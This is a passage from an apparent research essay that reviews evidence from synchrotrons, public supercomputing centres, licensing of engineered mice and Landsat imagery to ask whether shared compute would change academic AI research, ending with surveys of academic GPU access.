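The AI professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens put more weight on how CERN is run. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their case for a single centre with CERN's "independence, stability and collaboration". They warn against diluting the idea and do not think distributed investments in computing are enough. European policy has so far favoured several sites. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for seven AI "gigafactories" (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

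Brundage, who supports a CERN for AI, blames the lack of progress mainly on the absence of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is more critical. It argues that the realistic versions would do little for safety, and that the versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are unlikely to happen. It calls instead for a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The essay assumes that weak enforcement and a lack of political will are the main obstacles to AI safety, so its conclusion is less convincing to readers who think missing research is the bigger problem.

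The comparison with CERN has other weaknesses. The LHC has no commercial rival, and its physicists have no product to sell. A public laboratory competing with AI companies would have an interest in its own models looking good, which could weaken its independence on safety. The think tank also lists security among its four essentials, and tight security would make it harder to release models and data for others to check. The LHC's safeguards might be easier to copy than its size, since two separate teams could test the same model, using methods they had fixed in advance, with far fewer than 200,000 chips.

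### Free time for those who publish

The Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire is Britain's national synchrotron. Its electrons travel around a ring 561 metres long and give off X-rays, which pass into separate laboratories called beamlines, each designed for particular kinds of experiment. Over 14,000 researchers use it and about 700 staff support them, according to Harwell Campus, the science park where it stands. The researchers study anything from viruses to jet engines.

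*My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013) describes how groups get time on a beamline. A group submits a proposal that names the beamline and the hours it wants. One panel judges the science and another judges whether the experiment is technically feasible. A group can apply for a single project of up to six months or a programme of up to two years, and several groups can pool their time in a block. British academics can have their travel paid, and users can post their samples for the staff to test.

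Academics pay nothing for this beam time. Companies also pay nothing if they commit to making their results public, but they must pay to keep them confidential. In 2013 Diamond gave 80% of its time to outside users and let industry have at most a tenth of that. This pricing rule gives companies a reason to publish without forbidding confidential work. It also lets users decide whether to publish, whereas an evaluator who studies a closed AI model may need the developer's permission. A promise to publish probably works less well for failed experiments, which are hard to publish in a journal.

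Scientists who used Diamond told Helmers and Overman that without it they would have either gone to similar machines abroad or been unable to pursue their line of research. If their accounts are right, Diamond changed what the second group studied, but Helmers and Overman do not say how many scientists were in that group.

### What happened to research near Diamond

Diamond opened in 2007 beside an existing cluster of laboratories near Oxford. Research there might have grown faster than elsewhere anyway, so a simple comparison with the rest of Britain could overstate Diamond's effect. Helmers and Overman used a better comparison, Daresbury, near Manchester, which already had a synchrotron and was where the government first planned to build Diamond. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that paid 14% of the cost, pressed for Oxfordshire, and the government agreed in 2000.

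Helmers and Overman used difference-in-differences to compare the change in the number of papers within 25 kilometres of Diamond with the change around the runner-up site. They counted papers based on experiments at Diamond and, for each of these, the five papers with the most similar reference lists. Trends in the two places were similar before 2007, which supports the comparison. The older synchrotron at Daresbury closed in 2008, which could have held back research there and exaggerated Diamond's effect. The result held when they added a third cluster, in Newcastle, as a check.

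The 2013 working paper puts the increase near Diamond at about six standard deviations. A standard deviation was probably a small number of papers, because most British districts published few or no papers of this kind. In their summary of the published version for LSE Business Review, Helmers and Overman report that scientists within 25 kilometres produced around 11% more papers over 2000–2010 because they were near the machine. Some of the extra papers came from research that had not used Diamond, and they attribute these to scientists learning from one another.

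The growth came mostly from new scientists, and few established ones moved to be near the machine. In the working paper, only 28 scientists changed location after Diamond opened. Five moved into the 25-kilometre circle and five moved out. The two versions differ on research that did not use the machine. The working paper found no significant rise in the number of people doing it, so the same scientists seemed to be writing more. According to the later summary, most of this growth also came from an increase in the number of scientists. The abstract of *My Precious! The Location and Diffusion of Scientific Research* (Helmers and Overman, 2017) also attributes the effect to an increase in inputs.

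Any benefit that every laboratory shared equally would cancel out of the comparison, so the 11% does not measure extra British science. The way the working paper selects related research is also a weakness, because it looks for papers similar to those written at Diamond. If groups near Oxford used Diamond most, that search may turn up more of their other work.

Still, the study suggests that equal access rules do not lead to equal use. Diamond was open to every British university and offered to pay for travel, but nearby researchers gained most. Researchers can use a supercomputer from anywhere, so distance should matter less for shared compute. But distance could matter if new users depend on advice from experienced staff and colleagues.

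### Public protein structures and the race to finish them

Many biologists who visit synchrotrons want to know the shape of a protein. They grow crystals of it, record how the crystals scatter X-rays, and fit a three-dimensional model to the measurements. Since 1999 most journals have required them to deposit their data in a public repository, the Protein Data Bank, when they publish. Before then, some held data back to stay ahead of competitors. The repository also holds standard measures of quality, including the resolution of the data and how well the model fits them, so anyone can see how carefully a team worked.

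Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), used these records to test whether competition makes science worse. They reasoned that a biologist who spends longer on a structure improves it but risks losing credit to a faster team. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), they found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Important proteins attract more teams, so they predicted that biologists would rush those the most.

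They measured a structure's importance by predicting its citations from facts that biologists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th, and teams finished them more than two months faster. Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

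Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work on. Controlling for complexity made little difference, but no such control is perfect, so they also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal article, against more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty were the explanation, the link between importance and poor quality should have been equally strong for both kinds of team, but it was weaker among the structural genomics groups. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields who were told that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

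Later teams usually improved the structures, eventually recovering most of the lost quality. But improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that biologists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion on these repeated experiments since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty about the cost per structure. The narrower range is equivalent to about 19,000 to 55,000 experiments.

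The deposit rule made rushed work visible and gave others a starting point for improving it, but it didn't remove the reward for finishing first. Some astronomers have a similar worry about immediate data release. Funding seems to have made more difference in structural biology. The structural genomics groups worked more carefully on important proteins, and their task also led them to study structures that other teams had little reason to choose.

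## Public supercomputing centres and university research

Supercomputers are the shared scientific instruments most like the machines AI researchers now borrow. Since the mid-1980s, the NSF has funded national centres where university scientists can run large calculations for free. However, most studies of what universities gain from supercomputers have looked at machines on the universities' own campuses.

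### Why NSF opened the centres

In mid-1982 there were about 50 supercomputers in the world. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had four Cray-1s each, and a few federal centres had machines for atmospheric, fusion or aerospace research. Only three American universities had a supercomputer. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) traced the shortage to decisions made a decade earlier. NSF ended its programme for university computing facilities in 1972, and IBM dropped its generous academic discounts at about the same time. No American campus installed the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, although several foreign universities gave researchers access to one.

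The astrophysicist Larry Smarr described the consequences in a paper for Lax's panel. Colleagues who wanted to simulate black holes or exploding stars went to the weapons laboratories, and many ended up working there. Others flew to Munich, where a Max Planck Institute had a Cray-1 for physics and astrophysics. Even employees of the weapons laboratories could often get more time for astrophysics in Munich than at home. Visitors had a few days to a few months to finish, so they worked up to 100 hours a week and had little time to think about their results. Smarr admitted that most of this was anecdotal. He also had a stake in the argument, because he was campaigning for a machine at the University of Illinois, where he later ran the centre.

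A lack of machines was only part of the problem. In 1984 Physics Today reported that some of the country's few advanced computers, including three on university campuses, sat idle much of the time. Scientists didn't know how to use them, and the way universities recovered the costs discouraged use. Lax's panel had also noticed that leading scientists were clamouring for computer time while some machines were underused.

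NSF first bought time on existing computers and gave more than 5,000 hours of it to over 200 projects at 80 institutions. It then chose Princeton, Cornell, Illinois and the University of California at San Diego to host centres. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* put the grant at $200 million and described plans to connect about 30 other schools. A fifth centre, in Pittsburgh, followed in 1986.

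### How the centres shared out time

Each centre set up a board of computational scientists to review requests. The boards also checked how efficiently applicants' programs ran, and centre staff helped speed up the slow ones. Critics objected that this process was separate from NSF's ordinary grant review and might let weaker science through.

Bement, Kollman and colleagues (1995) tested that objection in *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer*. They looked up the review scores for NSF grant proposals by 320 scientists who had led substantial projects at the centres. The scores were no better or worse than those of a random sample of NSF grants. This suggests that the centres served scientists of about average quality for NSF grantees, but it doesn't show that the boards picked the best requests, because the reviewers had scored the grant proposals and not the computing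 projects.

Scientists asked for at least twice as much time as the centres had. About 8% of users received about 80% of the centres' time, and this split stayed roughly constant over five years even though the individuals changed. *Supercomputer Installations Gearing Up For Next Decade*, by Anderson, recalls early fears that the network would cater to a "computational elite". Bement and colleagues thought such concentration was right for a national centre because its purpose was to make the largest calculations possible, and smaller users could go to regional or campus machines.

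Demand from applicants largely determined how much computing time each field received, as it did with observing time on Hubble. Cosmology and materials science produced some of the best-known early results. Engineers' share grew, and many of them were new users. Geoscientists used the centres heavily even though atmospheric scientists already had a national centre. Computational biology barely existed when the programme began, but ten years later it was among the fastest-growing parts of biology.

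### Whether free time changed what scientists studied

Some critics told the task force that free computer time distorted "not only how research gets done, but what research gets done". A scientist might choose a problem that suited the supercomputer because it was free to use, even though the same public money could have paid for a graduate student or a cheaper local computer.

Bement and colleagues replied that every federal research programme influences what scientists do, and that NSF had meant this one to. NSF wanted more scientists to use computation in their research, so the machines had to be attractive. They also saw little evidence that free computer time led to bad choices, and noted that virtually every user also had a powerful workstation. The workstation point is a weak rebuttal, because owning one doesn't show which problem a scientist would have chosen without the centre.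 The task force was also NSF's own, and three of its members worked at NSF.

Both sides therefore agreed that the centres were supposed to change research but disagreed about whether the change was worth the money. It is harder to establish how much the centres changed research. Smarr's astrophysicists already had their questions and had crossed the Atlantic to work on them, so a centre at home would mainly have changed where and how well they worked. The growth of computational biology looks more like a new research agenda, but software and small computers were improving at the same time, and the field would probably have grown without the centres.

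The centres' staff may also have influenced the research agenda. Bement and colleagues wrote that the staff did so indirectly, by helping to shape the technology scientists used. Computer makers contributed discounts, equipment and personnel worth between 34% and 57% of NSF's own contribution, depending on the year. The task force saw no obvious harm in this, partly because each centre dealt with a different set of companies. But relying on one supplier could be risky. The Princeton centre had taken a chance on a new computer from ETA, and NSF closed the centre after the company failed.

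### How quickly the benefits fade

Supercomputers become obsolete quickly, as Bement and colleagues noted, whereas a telescope can stay useful for decades. A university has to replace its machine every three to five years to keep up with modern research, and running one can cost as much as a small or medium-sized academic department. Anyone who builds public compute for AI faces the same recurring costs.

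Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, tried to measure how fast the benefits of having a large computer fade for a university. They used the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest computers, to see which universities had a large machine and when. They then compared each of 193 institutions with its own average over the years up to 2007. The table shows the change in a university's NSF funding and number of papers associated with one more appearance on the list.

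| | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF funding | +$2.4 million | −$1.3 million (not significant) | −$3.1 million |
| Papers | +60 | +13 (not significant) | −63 |

The same-year estimates are imprecise, ranging from $0.8 million to $4.1 million and from 19 to 100 papers. Apon and colleagues concluded that investment in supercomputers benefits a university immediately but loses its value within two years unless the university keeps investing. The University of Arkansas' press release about the study, *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*, goes further, saying that funding and papers fell at institutions that did not maintain their investment. The regression did not compare universities that kept investing with those that stopped.

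The figures don't fit the advice to keep investing very well either. For a university that stays on the list every year, all three estimates apply at once, and they add up to about minus $2 million in funding and plus 10 papers. The case for steady investment rests more on a simple correlation of 0.67 between the number of lists a university had appeared on and its NSF funding, but large research universities would be likely to have more of both.

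It is also unlikely that the computer led to 60 extra papers in the same year, because scientists need time to learn a new machine, run their calculations and publish. A university that is already expanding may hire scientists, win grants and buy a supercomputer at about the same time. If NSF helped to pay for the machine, that grant could raise the funding figure. Apon and colleagues used undergraduate enrolment to adjust for the fact that funding and papers influence each other, but this adjustment does not account for why some universities bought supercomputers and others did not.

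The study gives several reasons for the later decline. For example, NSF counts a multi-year grant in the year it awards it, so a good year may be followed by a quiet one even if the research continues. And because the study compares each university with its own average, a very good year makes the others look worse. The negative figures are therefore weak evidence that supercomputers stop being useful after two years. There is much better evidence that the hardware needs replacing every few years.

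### Gains in chemistry but not in computer science

Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014) compared individual departments in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, using a national survey of American doctoral programmes from 2005–2006. They counted a department as having a supercomputer if its university had appeared on the Top500 at any time from 2000 to 2006.

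Each department's efficiency score is based on two inputs, the number of faculty and the average entrance-exam score of new graduate students, and two outputs, papers and doctorates. The best-performing departments in a field set the standard for what is possible with given inputs. By that standard, a department that scores 0.5 could produce twice as many papers and doctorates with the same faculty and students.

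| Field | Departments with / without a supercomputer | Mean score with | Mean score without | More efficient with one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 61 / 119 | 0.63 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Civil engineering | 53 / 77 | 0.63 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Physics | 64 / 97 | 0.95 | 0.86 | Yes |
| History | 56 / 81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Yes, but doubtful |
| Ecology and evolutionary biology | 39 / 55 | 0.69 | 0.62 | Mixed |
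| English | 44 / 75 | 0.94 | 0.92 | No |
| Computer science | 52 / 75 | 0.53 | 0.50 | No |
| Economics | 53 / 64 | 0.56 | 0.64 | No |

The scores in different fields aren't comparable, because Apon and colleagues had to use a different method for physics, history and English. The size of the gain also depends on the method. In the table, chemistry departments with a supercomputer score about 1.8 times as high as those without one, but only about 1.5 times as high if the method allows efficiency to differ between large and small departments.

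In computer science, the field closest to AI research, departments with a supercomputer were less efficient than those without one after Apon and colleagues corrected for an upward bias in the average scores. They suggest that a local machine may lead computer scientists to build experimental systems, which could take longer per paper than theory. If so, the machine changed what they studied, and counting papers made that change look like a loss. The study has no data on research topics, so this is a guess.

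Press accounts differ from the paper on the fourth field to benefit. The paper's abstract lists history, as does the journal version of the same title (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015). HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) instead lists evolutionary biology, but also reports that results for biology were mixed. The study covered only one kind of biology, so HPCwire gives two different results for the same field. "Mixed" is correct, because one version of the test found a clear gain and the other found none.

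History passed the test, but the two averages are almost identical (0.943 and 0.937). Because of their method, Apon and colleagues also had to base the test on random subsets of only seven departments with a supercomputer and nine without. They mention that some historians use supercomputers to analyse digitised texts, but warn that the result may be spurious. The safest conclusion is that the study found gains in three fields.

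Those three gains may not be due to the computers. Universities that can afford a supercomputer tend to be rich, and the scores do not account for laboratory equipment, research staff or grant money. The results for English and economics are some evidence against wealth as the explanation, since a general advantage of rich universities should have appeared there too. But money probably matters more in chemistry, where research needs expensive equipment, than in English. Apon and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show whether the computers caused the difference.

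Both studies also bear on shared compute only indirectly, because they compare universities that had a large machine on campus with universities that did not. Scientists without a local machine could still apply for time on national supercomputers, so if the gap in chemistry is real, remote access did not close it. Apon and colleagues think local machines are easier to use because researchers know the support staff and face simpler procedures. This fits what happened at Diamond, where nearby scientists gained most from a machine that was open to the whole country. However, some universities with machines on the Top500 shared them with outsiders, and other universities had large machines that never made the list, so the two groups were less distinct than they appear.

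Apon and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had "not yet considered" how supercomputers might change the nature of research. They were at an early stage of sorting chemistry papers into types to find out.

### Staff and star researchers

More recent studies have looked at staff as well as computing hardware. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (Smith, Gemmill and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly records from five American research universities. It measures computing capacity directly, partly because the Top500 has become a poorer guide to what a campus owns. The number of papers rose with both computing capacity and spending on computing staff. An extra $100,000 for staff, roughly one salary, was associated with about 137 more papers a year, far more than one person could have caused. Growing universities probably spent more on everything, so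 the study is better evidence that staff and research grow together than that one produces the other.

Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, used a stronger design, a difference-in-differences comparison of universities with and without access to high-performance computing platforms. They measured "innovation efficiency", or how much innovation a university gets from its resources. Access significantly improved innovation efficiency, but the size of the improvement varied with the university's region, ranking and type. The relationship was also non-linear and depended on how many elite researchers a university had and on the quality and volume of its output. The same amount of computing may therefore help one university much more than another.

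Wang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to a wider scope of research, which is closer to a change in agenda than anything Apon and colleagues measured. But a university could broaden its research by hiring people who already worked on other topics, and Wang and colleagues also attribute the gains to the platforms attracting top researchers. If those researchers moved from universities without a platform, difference-in-differences would count each move twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. The comparison is also doubtful if universities acquired their platforms as part of a wider expansion.

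### Anton, a machine for one kind of question

The computer Anton is a more direct example of how a shared machine can open up new questions. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, designed it to simulate how the atoms in proteins and other molecules move. Such a simulation advances in steps of a few millionths of a billionth of a second, so a millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps. Each step has to wait for the one before, so adding more ordinary processors helps only up to a point. Anton's custom chips made each step much faster. In 2010 the laboratory published a simulation of a small protein that covered a millisecond, about 100 times as long as earlier simulations of this kind.

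That year it also lent an Anton to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center for free, and the National Institutes of Health paid to run it. Academics could now simulate slower events, such as the changes of shape that open and close channels in cell membranes. Many had wanted to study these events for years, so Anton mainly helped them pursue questions they already had.

A committee convened by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the proposals, so the laboratory did not choose the projects. The owner's main condition was that the machine be used for non-commercial research at universities and other non-profit institutions. Academics were therefore largely free to choose which molecule to study and what to ask about it. But the design of the chips had already determined the type of research, because Anton could do little except simulate molecules. A biologist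 who needed to compare genomes, for example, could not use it for that work.

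## Cheaper access to research mice and satellite images

Apon and colleagues counted papers and doctorates at universities with supercomputers, but they had no data on what the research was about. Two studies of other research inputs do have such data. One is about biologists gaining easier access to genetically engineered mice, and the other is about satellite images of the Earth becoming cheaper and shareable among scientists. Both include who did the later research and which subjects it covered, so they are the most direct evidence on whether access changes research agendas.

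### DuPont's mice

Biologists study human diseases in mice with altered genes. By the 1990s they had three main ways of making such mice. The knock-out method deletes a chosen gene. The Oncomouse method, which a Harvard professor developed with some money from the chemical company DuPont, inserts genes that make the animal prone to cancer and other diseases. Cre-lox, which DuPont's own scientists developed, switches a gene on or off in a particular tissue. Creating a new line of mice took at least 18 months, so getting an existing one from a colleague or from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository in Maine, was much quicker.

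Patents covered all three methods. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, which the Jackson Laboratory supplied roughly at cost. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes how DuPont, which controlled the other two patents, was much stricter. Its licence required scientists to report on their experiments every year, limited how they could pass mice to colleagues, and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product of the research. Few universities signed. The Jackson Laboratory distributed Oncomice without a licence, so scientists could get them but risked a lawsuit, especially over applied research. No open repository supplied Cre-lox mice, and colleagues who had some often wanted co-authorship in return for sharing them.

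The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and another on Oncomice a year later. After that, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont also gave up its claims to what academics discovered with the mice.

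### How the economists counted new research

Biologists who create a line of mice publish a paper about it, and those who later use the mice normally cite that paper. The citations therefore show who used each line and for what. Murray and colleagues collected about 432,000 citations made up to 2006 to papers describing 2,171 lines. DuPont's patents covered 130 of these lines (28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco). The comparison group was 1,895 knock-out lines and 146 lines that breeders had developed from natural mutations, none of which the agreements affected.

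The economists applied difference-in-differences to the yearly citations, controlling for each paper's age and the calendar year. Because research takes time to be published, they counted the effect only from the second year after each agreement was signed.

They then checked each citing paper against earlier papers that had cited the same mouse. A senior scientist who had never been the last author on any of those earlier papers counted as new. (In biology, the last author usually runs the laboratory.) They treated institutions and journals the same way. They used keywords to detect new subjects. A citation database assigns these keywords, so scientists could not make their work look novel by choosing unusual terms. If scientists had used a mouse only to study breast cancer and someone then used it to study diabetes, "diabetes" would count as a new keyword for that mouse, even if many papers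 about other mice had already used it.

Citations to DuPont's mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison group. The table breaks down the change.

| What they counted | New to that mouse | Already linked to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% (borderline) |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

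These figures come from the 2009 working paper. The final version, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), also reports that easier access brought in new researchers and more diverse lines of research. Aghion (2016) was still presenting the 2009 estimates in a lecture that November, *Économie de la science*.

The effect also grew over time, from 22% in the first three years to 43% afterwards. If scientists had only been waiting to run experiments they had already planned, the effect would probably have faded once those experiments were finished.

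### More exploration or just more papers

Murray and colleagues expected exploration to increase because academics can choose their own projects. In their model, an academic who learns of a line of research takes its obvious next step with probability α and otherwise does something else. Openness lets scientists on other lines learn about it too, and if the first academic doesn't take the step, one of them does with probability φ. This raises the chance that somebody takes it from α to α + (1 − α)φ. If α is 60% and φ is 25%, the chance rises to 70%. A company can order its scientists to take the obvious step, so it gains less from openness.

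The keywords are the main evidence that this happened. If the agreements had only made familiar research cheaper, papers on familiar subjects should have increased too, but old keywords did not become more common. "Of Mice and Academics" also compares mice first described between 1992 and 1994. New keywords normally become rarer as a mouse gets older, because later papers cover similar ground. They kept declining for the knock-out mice but increased again after 1999 for DuPont's mice. The paper's explanation is that a laboratory that already has a mouse tends to stay within its speciality, while an outsider with a speculative idea won't pay a high price for an experiment that may fail.

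The 26% rise in new keywords is not convincing by itself, because citations also rose by 30%, and more papers would bring more new keywords even if each paper were no more novel than before. The contrast with old keywords is stronger evidence, because more papers of the usual kind should have increased both new and old keywords.

The economists also tested whether DuPont's mice had been on a different trend from the start. They found no sign of one, although the year-by-year estimates were imprecise. Once they allowed for separate trends, the initial gap between new and old authors was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between new and old keywords remained so. The evidence is therefore stronger for new topics than for new researchers.

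The study also follows mice rather than scientists, so it can't show what the scientists would have done otherwise. Murray and colleagues think the scientists whom the licence deterred had worked on different projects. If so, some of the extra research on DuPont's mice must have replaced other research, perhaps on knock-out mice. This would hardly distort the estimates, because the knock-out mice had about twenty times as many citations in total. But it means that research on DuPont's mice could have become more varied without biology as a whole becoming more varied.

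### Access and the terms of access

The 1998 agreement gave many scientists their first practical way to get Cre-lox mice. After it, citations to these mice more than doubled in basic-research journals, with no clear change in applied journals. Scientists could already get Oncomice, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal threat. After that agreement, citations to Oncomice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no clear change in basic-research journals.

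This fits the terms of the licence, since DuPont's claim on commercial products would mainly have worried scientists whose work might lead to such products. Terms of use can therefore affect what scientists study even when they already have the instrument. But the Cre-lox result comes from only 28 lines of mice, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. A developer could publish a model's weights but demand annual reports on what researchers did with them. Researchers could then study the model's internals, but those who expected to criticise the developer might still choose another model.

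### Whether the supply of new mice fell

The 2016 article found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Economists usually defend patents on research tools by arguing that people will make fewer tools if they can't profit from them. The agreements could have had this effect, because DuPont gave up much of its control over academic use.

Companies did not clearly lose interest either. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), a companion paper by the same economists, found no visible effect on private patenting related to Cre-lox mice. This is less surprising given that the agreements covered only academic and other non-profit research.

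The supply result concerns new mice that scientists made with existing methods. DuPont had already invented Cre-lox and paid for part of the work on the Oncomouse, so the result doesn't show whether a company would pay to develop the next method if it expected to give academics such easy terms. Similarly, academics with better access to existing open-weight models may well produce more variants of them, but a company still has to decide whether to train and release the next model.

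### Landsat images before and after 1995

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. Scientists use the images to study changes such as deforestation and the growth of cities. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and forbade buyers to share them. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

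*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied how research changed after satellite images became cheaper and could be shared. The average study in its data covered three places. If a study needed before and after images of each, the cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images. Both changes happened at the same time, so the paper can't show which mattered more.

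Its data cover about 24,000 publications up to 2005 by more than 34,000 authors. Software matched place names in titles and abstracts to the blocks of land, about 115 miles on each side, that single Landsat images cover. The number of publications grew quickly before 1985, levelled off under the private operator and rose steeply after 1995. Earth and environmental science as a whole showed no such break.

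Nagaraj and colleagues ran a more careful test based on clouds and technical faults, which had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others. Cheaper images should matter most where there are plenty to buy, so the researchers split the blocks at the median number of good images in 1985 and compared how research on the two groups changed after 1995. Publications per block tripled in the well-photographed group relative to the other, though the numbers were tiny, averaging 0.15 per block per year. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year, which averaged 4.7%, rose by about half.

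Science was expanding worldwide in the 1990s, especially in China, but the result held when the team left out Chinese blocks, and Landsat research grew faster than a sample of over 50,000 other papers in the same fields. The satellites also kept taking new images, but these didn't explain the gains either.

### Who began to use the images, and for what

Many of the places where scientists first published Landsat research after 1995 were in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China. Publications grew significantly more in lower-income countries than in rich ones. They also grew more at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50.

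To find out whether these newcomers asked different questions, Nagaraj and colleagues divided the papers after 1995 into two groups. "Incumbent" papers had at least one author who had used Landsat under the private operator, and "newcomer" papers had none.

| After 1995 | Newcomer papers | Incumbent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Places studied for the first time | 3,982 | 1,965 |
| Words new to Landsat abstracts | 26,632 | 13,348 |
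| New words per paper | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Journals new to Landsat research | 1,275 | 486 |

Newcomers wrote more papers, which accounts for part of the difference in the totals. After adjusting for this, the team found that newcomers' papers were still 15% more likely to introduce a new place. Many newcomers studied places relatively close to home. Outside the United States, the average distance between an author and a newly studied place was 3,196 kilometres. The team estimates that the average would have been 5,799 kilometres if incumbents had studied those places instead.

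New words could be noise, such as unusual place names or a change in jargon. The team therefore checked whether the new words formed groups, using a language model of the time that places words with related meanings close together. Newcomers' words were more closely related to one another than incumbents' words were. One group came from research on schistosomiasis, a disease spread by freshwater snails, and included "snail", "infection" and the name of the snail's genus. A Chinese researcher had used Landsat to study the disease in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored.

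The evidence that easier access led to more papers is stronger than the evidence that it led to new subjects. Nagaraj and colleagues say their figures on study locations are descriptive, not causal, and the word counts have no comparison group either. Some of the newcomers might have arrived anyway as computers became cheaper, and they would have brought their local interests. The mouse study has a better test of new subjects because its keyword counts have a comparison group. The Landsat study directly links the new people to the new subjects, which the mouse study does not do.

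### Copying a model and sharing a processor

Both studies concern inputs that economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Many scientists can use copies of the same Landsat image. Two laboratories can't experiment on the same mouse, but the Jackson Laboratory can breed more of the same line, so one biologist's order need not prevent another's. Open-weight models are also non-rival, because many groups can download the same weights.

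A GPU-hour is a rival good, meaning that only one group can use it, and an hour that nobody uses is lost. A programme with 100,000 GPU-hours to give away could cover five training runs of the size that Tice and colleagues needed. A sixth group could have its run only if one of the five gave up its place or the programme bought more processors.

The effect of shared compute is harder to predict from the mice and the satellite images because the operator of a shared computer has to turn some people away. After the agreements, nobody had to decide whether a biologist's idea deserved a Cre-lox mouse, and no panel judged whether snails in Sichuan were worth studying. If reviewers of compute applications prefer people with a record of similar work, free GPU-hours could favour proven ideas just as expensive mice did. Small allocations with a short form and little review would be closer to what happened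 with the mice, but they would be too small for large training runs.

Rationing also affects how much a study of shared compute could show. If a group that wins machine time starts a new line of research, a full estimate of the effect has to subtract what the next applicant would have done with the same hours. The extra research on DuPont's mice also took time that scientists could have spent on other work, but it did not use up mice that others needed.

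The two kinds of input also depend on each other. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads of Landsat images rose substantially after they became free online in 2008. But in *Open All of the Satellite Imagery Archives*, Morrison writes that hardly anyone he knows still downloads them. To analyze the whole planet, he says, people "bring the algorithms to the imagery", which companies such as Microsoft store on their own servers. This is one blogger's impression, but it makes sense, because processing millions of images takes far more compute than copying one. Nagaraj and colleagues also cite life-science research suggesting that access alone may not be enough for scientists who lack experience and other resources.

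AI researchers face the same problem with very large open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Free weights are therefore most likely to attract the kind of newcomers that Landsat attracted if the model is small enough to run on hardware they already have.

Like telescope time, rationed machine time can also produce outputs that others can copy. When an operator allocates 20,000 GPU-hours to one training run, a single group chooses what to train. But if that group releases its checkpoints and data, others can use them to study questions that the operator's panel never considered.

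## What academic AI researchers do with the compute they have

Free GPU-hours can change academic AI research only if a shortage of compute is limiting it. In surveys, most academics report having a handful of GPUs, and many want more. But researchers often rank people and data above compute as limits on their work. Most of this evidence concerns AI research in general, so it applies to safety and interpretability only indirectly.

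### Four GPUs for a few days

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. One respondent complained of waiting up to three days for a GPU. In 41% of cases, the university's cluster could not spread one job over several machines.

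Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and people short of GPUs may have been more inclined to reply. But in November 2026, Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still cited the survey's figures to describe the compute academics have.

Hao and colleagues found the same number of GPUs in a much larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. From 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, they picked out 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and used a language model to extract the hardware details. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. Most projects used between one and eight,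 and this hardly changed over the three years.

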